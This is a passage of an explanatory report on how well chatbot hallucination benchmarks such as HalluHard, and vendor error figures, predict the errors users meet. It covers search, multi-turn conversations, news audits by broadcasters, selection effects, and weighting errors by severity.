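| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 with search had the lowest average error rate of the configurations tested, but GPT-5.2 with search failed about half as often on programming, so a software company would have done better to choose GPT-5.2. The average also combines error rates per claim with error rates per answer and weights all four subjects equally, so it poorly predicts the errors most buyers would see.

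These rates differ from the share of statements that are false because, for legal claims, the judge is instructed to reject a citation if any detail is wrong, including the year or page, and to reject a claim that the source supports only in part. A correct statement of the law with the wrong page number therefore counts as a hallucination. This standard is sensible for a court filing but too strict for estimating how often a casual user would come away believing something untrue.

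Two postgraduate students checked the judge on about 120 claims from ten research answers, all in just one of the four subjects. The judge agreed with their consensus 97.0% of the time on whether the source was correct and 87.9% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. SAFE, the older search-based checker, agreed 94.0% and 81.8% of the time.

The models in the paper came out between August and December 2025, so their error rates are probably higher than those of current models. GPT-5.2 without reasoning had an average error rate of 58.8%, 13 percentage points lower than that of GPT-5, which came out four months earlier.

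Fan and colleagues asked models short questions about fictitious artworks and papers, and the same questions about obscure real ones. The models were more likely to decline questions about the fictitious items and to guess about the real ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure real items appear in the training data just enough to prompt a guess. A model that passes a test of invented subjects, such as the one in HalluLens, may therefore still make up details about a little-known local painter.

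### What search corrects

On research questions, search cut Claude Opus 4.5's false references from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%. These measures overlap because a nonexistent paper can't support a claim. Subtracting the false-reference rate from the overall hallucination rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Research claims (%) | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
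|---|---|---|---|---|
| False reference | 38.6 | 7.0 | 28.1 | 6.4 |
| Real source, unsupported claim | 45.4 | 22.6 | 47.2 | 46.2 |
| Passed both checks | 16.0 | 70.4 | 24.7 | 47.4 |

Search nearly eliminated false references for both models. It halved the other kind of error for Claude and barely changed it for GPT-5.2. Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they often had to describe papers without reading them in full. Claude cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to read and check.

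Search halved Claude's average error rate but had no clear effect on Claude's programming errors or GPT-5.2's legal errors. Both of those rates rose slightly, by amounts that chance could explain. A buyer who adds a search tool may therefore not see the error rate halve.

Search also helps less when it returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which this happens, and its hardest set targets questions that models such as GPT-4.1 almost never answer correctly. A low score on such a set shows that this kind of failure exists, but not how often users meet it, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty.

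### Errors that return later in a conversation

A chatbot receives the whole conversation again each time the user writes. If its first answer cites a court case that doesn't exist, that citation is part of the input for the next answer, and the model may treat it as fact. In HalluHard, hallucination rates rose over the three turns of conversation in law, research and medicine.

In the research conversations, the share of false references from the opening answer that came back later ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek-Reasoner (16 of 433) to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without reasoning (34 of 166). Fan and colleagues argue that models condition on their own mistakes. The repeated citations show that this happens, but they are weaker evidence that it causes most of the increase in errors. The follow-up questions also differed from the opening ones. The legal prompt asked for specific follow-ups, and narrow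 questions about case law may be harder. To separate the two causes, an evaluator could correct the false citation in the conversation history, ask the same follow-up question, and see whether the error rate falls.

The trend was the opposite in programming, where conversations tended to start with a broad request and narrow to fixing one function. A single-question test can therefore understate the errors in a long research conversation and overstate them in a programming session. However, the conversations had only three turns, and the simulated user only asked further questions. Real users sometimes object to an answer, which might lead the model to correct a mistake or make a new one.

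### Journalists' checks of AI assistants

Testing the finished product avoids guessing how search and other features will change a model's score. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study led by the BBC, is the largest such check described here. It covers how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answer questions about news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked questions such as whether Donald Trump can run for a third term, in 14 languages. According to DW (2025), they reviewed the answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

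Castanet's *AI chatbots make mistakes with news content nearly half of the time* reports that, of more than 3,000 answers, 45% had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious problems with sources, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. The overall rate is thus more than twice the rate of major accuracy problems. Reporter.gr's *Διεθνής μελέτη αποκαλύπτει σοβαρά λάθη και παραπληροφόρηση από βοηθούς Τεχνητής Νοημοσύνης*, a Greek news report, puts Gemini's rate of significant problems at 76%, mainly because of poor sourcing. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%.

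A test of memorised facts would miss some of these errors. Copilot left out the May 2025 election when it gave Portuguese election results. Perplexity wrongly claimed that the Portuguese broadcaster RTP had published nothing about accusations that Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute.

This design shows what a product told people who asked a particular set of questions. It can't show whether a wrong answer came from the model, the search tool or the pages the tool found. It also can't give the error rate for all news questions, because broadcasters chose the ones asked. As with Full Fact's daily questions, the products may have changed since.

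The BBC's own study in February 2025 found significant problems in more than half of answers. EBU and BBC report improvements since then but warn that the results of the two rounds are not directly comparable. The EBU said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis (EBU, 2025). A Polish research organisation presented a replication with similar results in January 2026 (Markowska, *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*, 2026). The EBU was still using the October 2025 figures in July 2026 (Advanced Television, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*, 2026).

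A smaller check shows that a controlled test can be a poor guide to errors in use. Futurism's *If You Use AI Chatbots to Follow the News* reports that Jean-Hugues Roy, a journalism professor in Montreal, asked seven chatbots every day for a month for Québec's five biggest news stories, with a link to an article for each. Of the 839 links they gave, 311 led to an actual article, and only 142 of those articles matched the chatbot's summary. That means 37% of the links worked, compared with about 93% of the references that passed in HalluHard's research test with search. The figures measure different things, because Roy needed exact addresses for local news and HalluHard's judge needed only to find the cited paper, but a publisher who used the 93% to predict how many news links would work would have been badly wrong.

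An error count can also miss what makes an answer misleading. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that chatbots can get facts right and still fail on context and judgement, in ways that lend legitimacy to conspiracy theories.

### Developers' error rates on real traffic

Developers can see what people ask their models, which outside evaluators cannot. When it launched GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI published error rates for four models on ChatGPT traffic with web browsing on.

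| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

Because of their mix of questions, these figures are probably the best available estimate of how often those models misled ChatGPT's users in 2025, provided that OpenAI graded the answers well. Outsiders can't check the grading because the conversations are private. The figures also can't be used to rank different companies' products, since one product's users may ask mostly for homework help and another's for medical advice.

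GPT-5 made fewer errors with reasoning than without it on both HalluHard and real traffic, but the reduction was larger on real traffic. Reasoning cut the average error rate on HalluHard by 10% (from 71.8% to 64.8%), while GPT-5-thinking's rate of incorrect claims on real traffic was 53% below GPT-5-main's. The comparison is rough because search was off in one case and on in the other.

The results published for 2026 models are harder to interpret. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 includes a section on cases that users had flagged. GPT-5.5 Instant became ChatGPT's default model in May. OpenAI says it made 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than its predecessor on prompts about subjects such as medicine and law, and 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on difficult conversations that users had flagged for factual errors (The Verge, 2026).

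A relative reduction doesn't give the rate itself. A 52.5% reduction could be a fall from 20% to 9.5% or from 2% to about 1%. OpenAI also described the new model's answers as tighter. If the comparison counts false claims rather than the share of claims that are false, shorter answers alone would lower the count.

Testing on conversations that users flagged for errors adds a selection effect. Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong and their mistakes are unrelated. On questions collected because the older model answered them wrongly, the newer one will be wrong about 10% of the time. It will seem to make 90% fewer errors, even though both are equally accurate. How much this affects OpenAI's figure depends on which models gave the flagged answers. The sample also leaves out every error that users didn't notice, and those are the errors most likely to have misled them.

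These figures soon go out of date because companies replace the products tested. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (6 August 2026) announced the replacement of GPT-5.5 Instant about three months after its release. ChatGPT got a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol, while Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, kept the July version under the same name. Paying ChatGPT users also got a slider for how much effort the model makes, a setting that can greatly affect the hallucination rate. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the high setting.

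A published score may come from a setting that customers can't buy. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then said that the higher score came from a reasoning level not commercially available for that model. Buyers therefore need to know the exact model version, effort setting and search tool behind a factuality score.

### Severity and detectability

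An error rate of 5% could mean 5 wrong middle names or 5 wrong drug doses in every 100 answers. It also matters whether the user notices the errors. In the invented example below, two assistants each make 50 errors in 1,000 answers.

| Error | Harm if believed | Chance the user misses it | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong middle name | 1 | 90% | 45 | 45 |
| Dose ten times too high | 100 | 20% | 4 | 1 |
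| Dose twice too high | 50 | 80% | 1 | 4 |

Weighting each error by its harm gives a total of 495 for assistant A and 345 for assistant B, so A looks more dangerous. If the harm counts only when the user misses the error, the totals are about 161 for A and 221 for B. A is now the safer assistant because its errors are more outrageous, which makes users more likely to notice them. For example, a nurse is likely to question a tenfold overdose.

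OpenAI's separate count of major errors and the broadcasters' category of significant problems are both coarse forms of severity weighting. In OpenAI's data, GPT-5-thinking made roughly 34 incorrect claims per 100 responses, but only about 5 of those 100 responses contained a major error, so most of its errors were probably minor. Counting only major errors can also change a ranking. GPT-4o had a slightly higher rate of incorrect claims than o3 but fewer responses with a major error. Rabanser and colleagues' safety measure for agents also takes severity into account.

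Another approach is to test only subjects in which mistakes are dangerous. Lu, Liu and colleagues built a medical benchmark from multi-turn dialogues and clinical case reports. The errors still need to be graded by severity, because a medical answer can contain both a wrong dose and a wrong publication year.

Weighting errors by severity would combine them into one score, but the right weights, like the right penalty for a wrong answer, depend on the use. Rare errors also make the score unstable. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 1,000, a test of 1,000 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. Publishing the number of errors at each level of severity lets buyers apply their own weights and see how few serious errors the result is based on.

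Evaluators can usually measure detectability by showing users answers with known errors and counting how many they catch. Citations are a good place to start. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Someone who does click can spot a missing paper in seconds, but finding that a real paper doesn't support a claim takes much longer. The students who checked HalluHard's judge needed around ten hours for about 120 claims.

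False references made up 37% of GPT-5.2's errors on HalluHard's research questions without search and 12% with it. The model made fewer errors overall with search, but a larger share of them cited a real source, which may make them harder to notice.

### Testing the prediction directly

HalluHard measures models on a test, and the EBU study measures products in something close to ordinary use. Neither shows whether a model that scores higher on the test will mislead fewer people. To find out, an evaluator would need to correlate benchmark scores with grades on samples of real conversations, using the same products, versions and settings for both.

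Checking whether benchmark scores predict errors in use requires data from many products. With ten, an observed correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the benchmark could be nearly useless or excellent. Adding versions of the same few models helps less than adding unrelated models, because related models tend to make similar errors. Even a correlation of 1 would show only that the benchmark ranks the products correctly, since the correlation would also be 1 if every product made ten times as many errors on the test as in use.

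A single buyer can get a usable answer with less work. It can draw 300 questions at random from its own users' requests, run them through the product it intends to deploy and have people check the answers. An observed error rate of 10% would then have a margin of about 3.4 percentage points either way. To test conversations, the buyer should sample them whole, and it will need more than 300 answers for the same precision because errors within one conversation are often related.
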